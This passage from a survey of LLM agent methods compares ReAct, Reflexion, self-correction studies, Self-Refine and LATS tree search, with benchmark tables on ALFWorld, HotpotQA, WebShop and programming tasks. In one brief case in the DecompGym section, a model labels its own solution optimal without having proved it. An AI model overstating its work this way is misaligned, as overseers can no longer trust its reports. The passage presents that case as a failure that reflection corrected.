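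Agents without thoughts often failed to split the goal into parts or lost track of where things were. On WebShop, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0% and the average score from 62.3 to 66.6. ReAct used a single worked example there but did better than the best trained model, which had learned from over 1,000 human demonstrations.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the content of the thoughts matters by comparing ReAct with an imitation of Inner Monologue. They rewrote the thoughts in the same example games to restate only the current goal and the part of it still to do. The agent no longer had examples of recognising that a part was finished, choosing the next part, or working out where an object might be, and it made mistakes in exactly these areas. All the agents in ALFWorld, a text game, receive the same observations, whereas the gains of the original Inner Monologue robot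 system came from reports that the SayCan model had lacked. The comparison therefore isn't evidence about the robot system.

Written thoughts also let a person correct an agent partway through a task. In one game, the agent was failing because one of its thoughts included a false sentence. When a person deleted that sentence and added a few hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. Without thoughts to edit, the person would have had to type many of the actions. This is one example, and Yao and colleagues left a systematic study to others.

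ReAct completed 78.4% of the ALFWorld games when run with a version of GPT-3. The paper doesn't report an acting-only result for that model, so this shows that the ReAct prompt worked with another model but not how much the thoughts contributed.

### Are the thoughts responsible?

The strongest challenge to these results came from *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024). It kept the ALFWorld set-up and changed only the worked examples, varying where the thoughts occur, what they contain and how closely the examples match the task. The 2025 journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati), added WebShop and agents that act without thoughts.

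To test placement, they moved all the thoughts in an example to the beginning, so that the agent would write one general plan before acting. To test content, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. In another version, they replaced the guidance with two actions that fail, with the game's reply "Nothing happens." The table shows the share of games completed.

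| Model | Acting only | ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Placebo | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44% | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 47% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Not reported | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 60% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 53.3% |

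For all four OpenAI models, one plan at the start worked better than thoughts spread through the game. For three of the five models, a placebo and failed actions each did better than real guidance.

The next test changed the example games. In one version, one of the two examples showed a different type of chore from the agent's, and in another version both did. For instance, an agent that had to clean something saw examples of cooling something. A third version kept the right type of chore but replaced the names of objects and places with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet".

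| Model | Matching examples | One mismatched | Both mismatched | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26.7% | 20% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60% | 6.6% | 50% |

When both examples showed a different chore from the one being tested, every model failed almost every time, although the chores share up to 80% of their actions. When GPT-3.5 Instruct had to put away two objects after seeing examples with one, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate similar examples, and that ReAct's performance comes from the similarity between the examples and the task rather than from the thoughts.

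### How far the challenge reaches

The experiments show that these models needed closely matching examples, which is a serious practical limitation because someone has to write new examples for every type of task. But the similarity of the examples can't explain why ReAct beat acting alone in the original experiments, since both prompts used the same example games. Showing that thoughts add nothing once similarity is accounted for would also require testing acting-only agents with mismatched examples, which the published results don't include.

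ReAct isn't the only method that needs similar examples. When Bhambri and colleagues put all the thoughts at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 46.6% with matching examples to 10.4% with two mismatched ones. The weakness seems to come from how these models learn from two examples, whatever those examples contain.

The acting-only results are better evidence against the thoughts, but they are mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the June version of GPT-4 did better without thoughts, while GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus did better with them. To save money, Bhambri and colleagues ran GPT-4 and Claude on only 60 games, where a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Most of the differences could therefore be due to chance. GPT-4's drop from 70.0% without thoughts to 26.7% with them is far too large for that, so writing thoughts lowered the success rate for that model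 and prompt.

One of their trajectories shows how this can happen. The task is to put a pencil on a shelf. The agent finds the pencil and reaches the first shelf, then writes that the shelf is empty, so it needs to find another. It rejects the second shelf because it has a mug on it. After more thoughts of this kind, the agent writes that no location accepts the pencil, and it fails a task that needed one more action. They also found that actions taken straight after a thought were invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

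The claim that the content of thoughts doesn't matter is weaker, because Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30% when a placebo replaced the real thoughts, as one would expect if it was using them. The claim about placement is stronger for ALFWorld but may not extend to other tasks. ALFWorld's rooms change only when the agent acts, so a general plan made at the start stays valid. Bhambri and colleagues point out that they could put all the thoughts at the start only because of this. They also didn't test question answering, where the agent in the Colorado example couldn't have known before step 3 that "High Plains" had two meanings.

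Bhambri and colleagues' WebShop results are weak evidence about the effect of thoughts. Every model scored 8% or less with or without them, whereas PaLM, an older model, had reached 30.1% by acting alone. The researchers suggest that the scores were low because their randomly chosen instructions were less similar to the example. A difference in the harness seems at least as likely, because formatting caused a similar result in ALFWorld. GPT-4o completed no games there because it wrote explanations before its actions and the program couldn't read its output. They kept the same program for all the models for consistency.

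### Tests on newer models

With a different set-up, GPT-4o does very well in ALFWorld. Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, compared four kinds of prompt on the 134 test games:

| Model | No thoughts | One plan at the start | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
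| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 21.6% | 30.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |

ReAct beat acting without thoughts by 7.5 to 27.6 points with all four models. It also did at least as well as acting without thoughts on two other sets of text games, ScienceWorld and Jericho. Kim and colleagues were promoting a replacement for ReAct, so they had no reason to make it look good. Their results make it unlikely that thoughts are generally useless to an agent, although they didn't test the version of GPT-4 that did so much worse with thoughts.

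The two groups largely agree on where to place the reasoning. In ALFWorld, writing one plan at the start worked at least as well as ReAct. In ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out simple science tasks, the two methods' success rates were within two points of each other for three of the models. The exception was the smallest Llama model, which succeeded 27.5% of the time with ReAct and 14.7% with one plan.

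They disagree about what the thoughts should contain. Kim and colleagues' method, ReflAct, changes only what the model writes before each action. In a typical ReAct thought, the agent notes that it has found a spray bottle and needs to take it next. In the ReflAct version, the agent notes that it is at the second cabinet and has found a spray bottle, which brings it closer to placing one on the toilet. With this change, the smallest model completed twice as many games. One reason may be that the agent keeps track of where it is and what it has already checked. In one failed game, a ReAct agent put a soap bottle back in a cabinet and then returned to the same cabinet to look for a bar of soap.

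Kim and colleagues also measured how strongly a thought affects the next action. They calculated the entropy of the smallest model's choice, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions and low when it favours one:

H = −Σₐ P(a | c) × log P(a | c)

Here c is the context, including the latest thought if there is one. The average entropy over the test games was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. With natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from an even choice among about 3.4 actions to one among about 1.3.

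The thought had this effect whether or not it was right. In one game, the agent had to heat an apple and had just opened the microwave. The model already favoured heating the apple before any thought was added. A relevant thought made that choice more certain, while a false one shifted probability to a wrong action. After writing a thought, the model relied mostly on it and much less on the earlier history. This fits both sets of findings, because a thought with that much influence can greatly help or harm the agent's performance. Even GPT-4o failed some games with ReAct that it completed without thoughts.

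None of these tests used a reasoning model. The loop of thought, action and observation is now standard in agents. Reasoning models write thoughts without being shown examples, so removing thoughts from the prompt no longer guarantees that the agent will stop writing them. Switching off a model's thinking mode may not be enough either. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tests whether six recent models still write out reasoning before the answer when that mode is off. A fair acting-only test on current models would need the same check, or it might compare two agents that both reason in writing.

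## How does Reflexion learn from failed attempts, and what feedback does it need?

A ReAct agent that fails a task and starts again has no record of what went wrong. In Reflexion, a language model writes advice after each failed attempt, and the agent reads it before trying again. Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement learning. Reflexion changes only the text in the context, whereas conventional reinforcement learning uses the outcome of an attempt to adjust a model's weights.

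### The loop

Reflexion has three parts. The actor attempts the task, using ReAct or a chain of thought. The evaluator, which can be a program or a language model, judges the attempt. The reflection model is a language model with its own prompt, and it turns the judgement into advice. One round goes as follows:

1. The actor produces a trajectory τₜ.
2. The evaluator gives it a score rₜ, which is often only "success" or "failure".
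3. After a failure, the reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier advice, and writes a new piece of advice sₜ.
4. The harness adds sₜ to a memory m, resets the environment and starts the actor again with the memory in its context.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent has no attempts left. If E is the evaluator and R is the reflection model, then

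rₜ = E(τₜ)

sₜ = R(τₜ, rₜ, m)

m ← the last Ω entries of (m, sₜ)

The limit Ω keeps the context short. Shinn and colleagues set it to three for ALFWorld and HotpotQA and to one for programming.

The third step is the hardest, because the failure signal doesn't show which action caused the failure. Conventional reinforcement learning finds this out gradually over many attempts. Reflexion uses a language model to infer it from a single trajectory, and only the next attempt tests whether the model's explanation was right.

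### One failed game and its second attempt

In one ALFWorld game, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it opens the drawers one by one and then goes to desk 1, which holds both a mug and a desk lamp. It picks up the mug and writes a thought that it must find a lamp, probably on a desk. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and the game returns "Nothing happens." It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found one, and tries twice to use it before the attempt ends in failure.

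In its reflection, the model writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there first. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

The explanation wrongly blames the order of the search. The agent failed because it overlooked a lamp on the desk in front of it. The useful part was the note about where the lamp was, and it helped only because the reset put everything back in the same place. In games like this, some of the gain from Reflexion may come from knowing where objects are rather than from better reasoning.

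### Gains on three kinds of task

Shinn and colleagues used a different evaluator for each kind of task. The table gives their main results. LeetCode Hard is a set of 40 difficult programming problems, and MBPP is a set of short Python problems similar to HumanEval.

| Task | Evaluator | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Hand-written rule, plus the game's completion signal | About 75% | 97% |
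| HotpotQA, text-davinci-003 | Answer key | 30% | 55% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 | Answer key | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| LeetCode Hard | Tests the model wrote | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The ALFWorld comparison is the fairest of these because both agents could retry. When the rule counted an attempt as failed, the comparison agent also started again, but without advice. It stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The Reflexion agent kept solving more games over 12 rounds and completed 130 of the 134, beating the comparison agent by 22 percentage points.

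The paper's headline gain on HotpotQA is 20 points, but for ReAct agents the gain ranged from 12 to 25 points depending on the model. The 11-point gain on HumanEval is measured against a single program from GPT-4, so it includes any benefit from the extra attempts and the test results. Reflexion also needs a fairly capable model. StarChat, a small open model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

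### Separating the reflection from the second try

To isolate the effect of written reflections, Shinn and colleagues gave a chain-of-thought agent the Wikipedia passages needed for each HotpotQA question, so that it only had to reason about them. One version saw its previous attempt before retrying. Another also saw a written reflection on that attempt, and its accuracy improved by 8 points more. Agents that retried without any memory solved none of the questions they had failed the first time. This is surprising because the researchers sampled the outputs at random, and later experiments with another model had very different results.

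They ran a similar test on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust, another programming language:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One program from GPT-4 | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program was finished, so it kept editing already correct programs and damaged some of them. With tests but no reflection, it could detect errors, but its fixes didn't help. The results suggest that tests and reflection work together, but each 8-point difference is only four problems.

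Reflexion failed on WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at each of 100 shopping requests because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. They suggest that the shop's search engine requires the agent to try very different queries, whereas an ALFWorld agent can see which actions are available. *Retroformer* (2023) trained the reflection model with reinforcement learning but reports only a 4% improvement in WebShop's success rate after four retries.

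### When the agent's own tests are wrong

In the programming experiments, the model writes up to six tests from the problem description, and the harness runs each program against them. These tests can miss a bug or require an output that the problem doesn't specify. The table shows what the agent does in each case, with the rates that Shinn and colleagues measured for Python.

| | The program is correct | The program is wrong |
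|---|---|---|
| **Its tests pass** | The agent submits a correct program (HumanEval 99%, MBPP 84%) | The agent submits a wrong program (HumanEval 1%, MBPP 16%) |
| **Its tests fail** | The agent revises a program that was already right (HumanEval 40%, MBPP 59%) | The agent revises a wrong program (HumanEval 60%, MBPP 41%) |

Each row adds up to 100% for each benchmark, so an MBPP program that failed its tests was more likely to be right than wrong.

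Shinn and colleagues consider accepting a wrong program more serious than rejecting a correct one, because the agent submits an accepted program immediately. When the tests reject a correct program, the model may still recognize that the test is wrong and leave the program unchanged. Shinn and colleagues attribute the poor MBPP result to the 16% of accepted programs that were wrong.

Reflexion scored three points below a single GPT-4 program on MBPP. Unless the drop was chance, it came from correct programs that failed the tests and that the agent then broke, as it did in the Rust experiment without tests. Wrong first programs that pass the tests limit Reflexion's gain but can't lower its score, because the agent submits the same program it would have submitted without Reflexion.

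Some tasks come with reliable tests. Each ARC puzzle, for instance, provides a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that connects them. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) uses these pairs as feedback within an attempt. If a program fails to reproduce the pairs, the agent can tell that the program is wrong without the answer key, but a program that reproduces them may still have the wrong rule.

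### What the answer key contributes

For some HotpotQA questions, an agent that is told its answer doesn't match the answer key can infer the correct one. One question asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The agent answered Pete Doherty and was told this was incorrect. On its second try, it wrote that both men had been in seven bands but concluded that Craig had been in more, and was marked correct.

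Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much of the gain depends on the answer key. They had models answer a question, then review their answer and try again for up to two rounds. In one version, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the key. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

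| Model | Answer | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | First answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Revised, with the key | 84.3% | 89.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Revised, without the key | 74.7% | 41.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | First answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 | Revised, with the key | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | Revised, without the key | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |

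With the key, every score rose. Without it, every score fell, including on the same 100 HotpotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used.

Even the gains with the answer key may have little to do with the model reviewing its reasoning. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of them wrong at first. Guessing twice at random among the four remaining options would correct half of these errors on average and raise the score to 87.9%, compared with the actual score of 89.7%.

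The scores fell without the answer key because the models couldn't judge whether their answers were right. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, the change was more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In one problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days, but when prompted to find problems with its answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake.

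That prompt's wording suggests there is a mistake to find, which may explain some of the damage. Huang and colleagues therefore tested two other models with more neutral wording, such as saying that the answer could be correct or incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo still didn't improve, though it lost only a point or two after two rounds. The score of Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. These experiments rule out a benefit only for the models and prompts tested in 2023, so other models may still be able to correct themselves.

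### Can a model check an answer better than it can write one?

For many problems, such as Game of 24, checking a solution is easier than finding one. Much of the hope for self-correction rests on language models also being better at checking solutions than finding them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested this with GPT-4 on tasks where a program can check every answer exactly. The tasks were Game of 24, colouring a map-like graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and Blocksworld, with both normal and disguised action names. Each method except the single answer had up to 15 rounds unless the table gives another number.

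| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks and criticises its answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| A program gives only right or wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| A program names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| 15 fresh attempts, checked by a program | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 fresh attempts, checked by a program | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

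GPT-4's own checking made the results worse on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, so the loop discarded good answers and continued until it ran out of rounds with a worse one. Its overall accuracy as a checker was still 72%, because most of the proposed solutions were wrong and it rejected those too. An evaluator's overall accuracy can therefore hide the most harmful kind of error.

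With a reliable program as the checker, fresh attempts without any feedback did about as well as revisions on most tasks. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from having enough guesses and a sound way to pick a correct one. If each guess had the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k guesses succeeds would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If every guess at a Game of 24 puzzle had the same 5% chance of being right, 25 guesses would solve 72% of the games, but in the experiment they solved 42%. Some games are much harder for the model than others, and extra guesses at those rarely help.

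Their conclusion fits Blocksworld less well. Naming the first faulty action there raised the score from 60% to 87%, 15 points above the score from 25 fresh attempts. This kind of feedback may help more with plans because a plan can be right up to one faulty step, and the model then knows which part to change. The title of another paper from that time, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), also says that models can repair an error once something else has located it.

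### Where a model's own feedback helps

Self-Refine uses neither an environment nor an answer key. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, have one model write a draft y₀ for a request x, give feedback on it and revise it, for up to four rounds:

fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Here M is the model, and fₜ is its feedback on draft yₜ. The examples in the prompt show feedback that points to a particular phrase or line and suggests a change. For instance, the feedback on a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead. These are some of the results with GPT-4:

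| Task | What the score measures | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a conversation | How often judges preferred it | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Inventing acronyms | How often judges preferred it | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Making programs faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Using 20 to 30 given concepts in a text | Concepts included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| GSM8K | Correct answers | 92.9% | 93.1% |

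The first two rows come from head-to-head comparisons of the draft and the revision, so they show which version the judges preferred, but not how much better it was.

Performance on math hardly improved, for the reason Huang and colleagues gave. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the GSM8K solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points. A model can probably tell from reading that a reply is dull or a program is slow, but it can easily miss one bad step in a calculation.

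The content of the feedback mattered for some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with general feedback and zero with none. When the task was to make programs faster, its scores varied much less, from 27.5% to 24.8%.

At least one of Self-Refine's large gains comes from a poor first prompt. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, the original prompt didn't clearly tell the model to include all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added this requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft, and Self-Refine then lowered this to 75.1%.

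For questions with a single right answer, a harness can reduce the harm from bad revisions by voting on the original and revised answers instead of always taking the revision. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 500 HotpotQA questions, using a version of Llama 2 trained for the task and a trained reflection model. A vote over six original answers scored 30.8%, and a vote over three originals and three revisions scored 32.0%, a gain of six questions in this sample. Using the answer key to decide, instead of a vote, scored 36.8%.

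More capable models don't necessarily correct themselves better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes work by Li in which weaker models fixed a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. A stronger model has already avoided the easy mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to fix. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that researchers should ask which tasks benefit from self-correction instead of whether it works in general. Researchers have also trained models to correct themselves, rather than prompting them to.

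### Reflection or a fresh start on newer models

An agent that can detect a failed attempt can retry from scratch instead of reflecting on it. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that Reflexion and other complex agents did not outperform simple ways of retrying on HumanEval, and Reflexion cost over 50% more than one of them. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis, 2025) found that retrying without written feedback often beat more elaborate methods when the agent had a signal that its answer was wrong.

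One reason is that a model tends to repeat what is in its context. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small programming models often wrote nearly the same program again when given their previous one. Reflection reduced this repetition but didn't remove it. It scored 6.1 points below fresh attempts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and only matched them with a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), which used an open-ended task, reflection improved every model's pass rate, but 85% of the attempts after a reflection repeated the original type of failure.

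In *VRL-Bench*, the most direct test of reflection in agents, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models up to six attempts at each task, with and without reflections. Both versions shared the same first attempt, so any difference came from the later attempts. MiniWoB consists of short tasks on web pages.

| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
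|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion helped two models and slightly hurt the third. The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano is too large to be chance, so Reflexion's failure on WebShop in 2023 did not reflect a permanent limit of the method. But a real shopping agent that learned from failed attempts could buy several wrong products first.

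Bai and colleagues also retested Reflexion on ALFWorld and HotpotQA, using GPT-4o mini. On HotpotQA, plain retrying raised the score from 36% to 50% over five attempts, and Reflexion reached 49%. The gain from plain retrying conflicts with the original experiment, in which plain retries solved no new questions. If retrying alone recovers 14 questions in 100, comparing Reflexion with a single attempt greatly overstates the value of reflection.

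On ALFWorld, the agent completed 76.1% of the games when it always saw its reflections and 74.6% when it never did. The two versions succeeded on different games, with 15 completed only with reflections and 13 only by plain retrying. When the harness hid the reflections before a random quarter of retries, the agent completed 81.3%, though this final score isn't clearly different from the other two. A mistaken diagnosis can keep an agent repeating the wrong approach, and occasionally retrying without reflections gives it a chance to try another.

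Their own method tries to balance the two. After each failure, the model lists several strategies and divides the remaining attempts among them. In one case, the agent had bought the wrong foundation but selected the requested colour. The model kept the colour and assigned three of the five remaining attempts to finding a different product, and the next attempt succeeded. The method beat plain retrying in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. The comparison gave each method the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens.

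Even reasoning models got no measurable benefit from Reflexion without a dependable evaluator. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested a version in which a language model judges the trajectory after every action and the agent continues without a reset. The paper measured how closely the agents' commands matched the correct ones in 250 requests involving several household devices. GPT-5 mini scored 86.2% with a plain prompt, 85.3% with ReAct and 84.7% with Reflexion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.0%, 77.7% and 76.6%, respectively. These differences are within the margin of error.

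The clearest recent gains come from feedback that identifies the defect. In *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 12 current models wrote programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as cutting rolls of material to fill orders with as few rolls as possible. Each program had to use a prescribed method and come within 1% of the best possible result. GPT-6 Astra read the code to check the method and explained any objection. Across all models, 119 first attempts failed; one retry with reflection fixed 94 of them, compared with 67 for one fresh attempt.

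The benefit of reflection depended on what the feedback contained. After an objection to the method, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases, compared with 25 of 64 when the model was told only that its result wasn't good enough. That message is also oracle feedback, because it relies on a stored optimum, while an objection to the method requires only the code and the instructions.

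Starting over isn't always enough to fix a mistake. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a program that found a solution with 87 pieces and labelled it optimal, although the program had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated. Without reflection, the model made the same mistake in all ten attempts. After reading the objection that the label was unjustified, it added the missing check on its second attempt and proved that 87 pieces was optimal.

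That single model accounts for much of the advantage. If unproved claims of this kind count as successes, reflection's lead after one retry shrinks from 27 cases to 8. The reflecting models also saw their previous code, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the advice. With up to ten attempts, reflection fixed 117 of the 119 failures and fresh attempts fixed 110, so reflection mostly helped models reach a working program sooner.

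## How can an agent search over actions that change its environment?

Tree of Thoughts can drop a bad partial solution by deleting text, but this doesn't undo any changes an action has made to the environment. To try a different action from an earlier point, an agent needs the harness to restore the environment to that point. Otherwise, it has to explore without acting.

| How the agent explores another branch | What this requires | Main weakness |
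|---|---|---|
| Reset the environment and repeat the earlier actions | The same actions must always have the same results | Slow, especially late in a task |
| Restore a saved copy | The harness must control everything the actions change | Can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a sent email |
| Predict the results without acting | A model that knows how the environment responds | The prediction may be wrong |

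The agent also needs a rule for choosing which branch to continue. The best-known method, LATS, differs most from Tree of Thoughts in this rule.

### How LATS works

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method originally developed for games. Monte Carlo tree search keeps updating its estimate of each state based on the results of the branches below it, whereas Tree of Thoughts rates a state only once, when it first reaches it. Wei and colleagues consider Monte Carlo tree search well suited to tasks where ratings are unreliable or where only a finished attempt can be judged, and many agent tasks are like this.

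Each node of the tree holds the task x with the actions and observations so far:

s = [x, a₁, o₁, …, aᵢ, oᵢ]

Zhou and colleagues describe one round of the search as six operations:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the first state, the program repeatedly moves to the child with the highest UCT score (defined below) until it reaches a node without children.
2. **Expansion.** The model samples several next actions from that node, usually five. The harness runs each one and stores the observation in a new child node.
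3. **Evaluation.** The model reads each new trajectory, including the latest observation, and scores it.
4. **Simulation.** The program continues from the most promising child, expanding and evaluating as before, until the attempt ends, for example with a submitted answer.
5. **Backpropagation.** The result of the attempt updates the value of every node on the path that led to it.
6. **Reflection.** If the attempt failed, the model writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. Later rounds include the failed trajectory and this advice in the context of both the agent and the evaluator.

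The search stops when an attempt succeeds or when it has used up its budget of attempts.

The model has more information when it evaluates an action after seeing the observation. For example, a search query may look sensible but return a page of results about something else. Tree of Thoughts would have to rate the query without seeing that page.

The value of a new node combines two scores:

V(s) = λ × LM(s) + (1 − λ) × SC(s)

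LM(s) is the model's score for the trajectory. SC(s) is a self-consistency score, which is higher if the model proposed the same action several times when sampling. Suppose the model scores a state at 0.8 and proposed the action that led there in three of five samples, so SC(s) is 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the state's value is 0.7. Zhou and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for HotpotQA and 0.8 for programming and WebShop.

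### Choosing between two branches

If the program always continued from the node with the highest value, it might never return to a good branch that had one unlucky result. UCT, which stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", therefore adds a bonus for nodes that the search has rarely visited:

UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s))

N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, and w sets the size of the bonus. After an attempt with result r, each node on the path gets a new value:

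V(s) = (V_old(s) × (N(s) − 1) + r) / N(s)

Here N(s) already includes the new visit, so the value is an average over all visits.

Suppose w = 1 and the parent has had ten visits, seven to child A and three to child B. B has the lower value but the higher UCT score, so the program tries B. If that attempt fails and returns 0, B's value falls from 0.4 to (0.4 × 3 + 0) / 4 = 0.3, and the program chooses A next.

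| | Value | Visits | UCT score | Value after B fails | Visits | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | 0.6 | 7 | 1.17 | 0.6 | 7 | 1.19 |
| Child B | 0.4 | 3 | 1.28 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.07 |

A's score rises slightly even though A has no new visits, because its parent now has 11. A branch's bonus keeps growing while the program chooses other branches, until the program returns to it.

Wei and colleagues recommend updating values by averaging for tasks with noisy scores, such as mathematics. For programs that must pass tests, they recommend keeping the best result found below a node, since one working program is enough.

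### What LATS gained, and from what feedback

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions, with and without access to Wikipedia. The original version of RAP, which also uses Monte Carlo tree search, predicts the results of actions instead of carrying them out.

| Method | Without Wikipedia | With Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (chain of thought or ReAct) | 34% | 32% |
| Many separate attempts | 38% | 38% |
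| Reflexion | Not tested | 51% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 55% | 39% |
| RAP | 60% | 54% |
| LATS | 62% | 63% |

LATS answered 63% of questions correctly in at least one of up to 50 attempts, almost twice the share that ReAct answered correctly in a single attempt. But LATS received oracle feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, so it could stop at the first correct one.

Access to Wikipedia raised LATS's score by only one question. Most of the gain in this experiment seems to have come from trying many answers against the answer key, not from finding better evidence. That makes the low score for many separate ReAct attempts surprising, especially since plain retrying helped much more in Bai and colleagues' experiments. The comparison favours LATS if the separate attempts didn't benefit from the answer key in the same way.

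The figure for Tree of Thoughts with ReAct is also uncertain. The main results give 39%, but a cost comparison in the same paper gives 49% for 50 attempts and 39% for 30.

Removing parts of LATS shows which ones mattered:

| Version of LATS | HotpotQA score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63% |
| Without reflection | 58% |
| With depth-first search instead of Monte Carlo tree search | 42% |
| Without the model's score for each state | 37% |

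Without the model's score, the search did no better than separate attempts, because it had nothing to guide it until an attempt ended. Reflection led to five more correct answers, which could be chance in a sample of 100 questions. Halving w, which sets the size of the exploration bonus, to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 55%, while doubling it to 2 did not improve accuracy. The best result, 71%, came from searching first with chains of thought and turning to Wikipedia only after that failed.

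The programming results are better evidence for practical use, because the feedback came from tests that the model wrote itself. Each action was a complete program, and the feedback was the share of those tests it passed. With GPT-3.5, LATS solved 83.8% of HumanEval problems, compared with 68.1% for Reflexion and 56.9% for ReAct. With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7% and Reflexion solved 91.0%, a difference of about three problems.

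On WebShop, LATS had an average score of 75.9 and a success rate of 38%, compared with 64.2 and 35% for Reflexion. But LATS could make up to 30 attempts, and so up to 30 purchases, for each of the 50 instructions.

### Resetting a website and repeating the clicks

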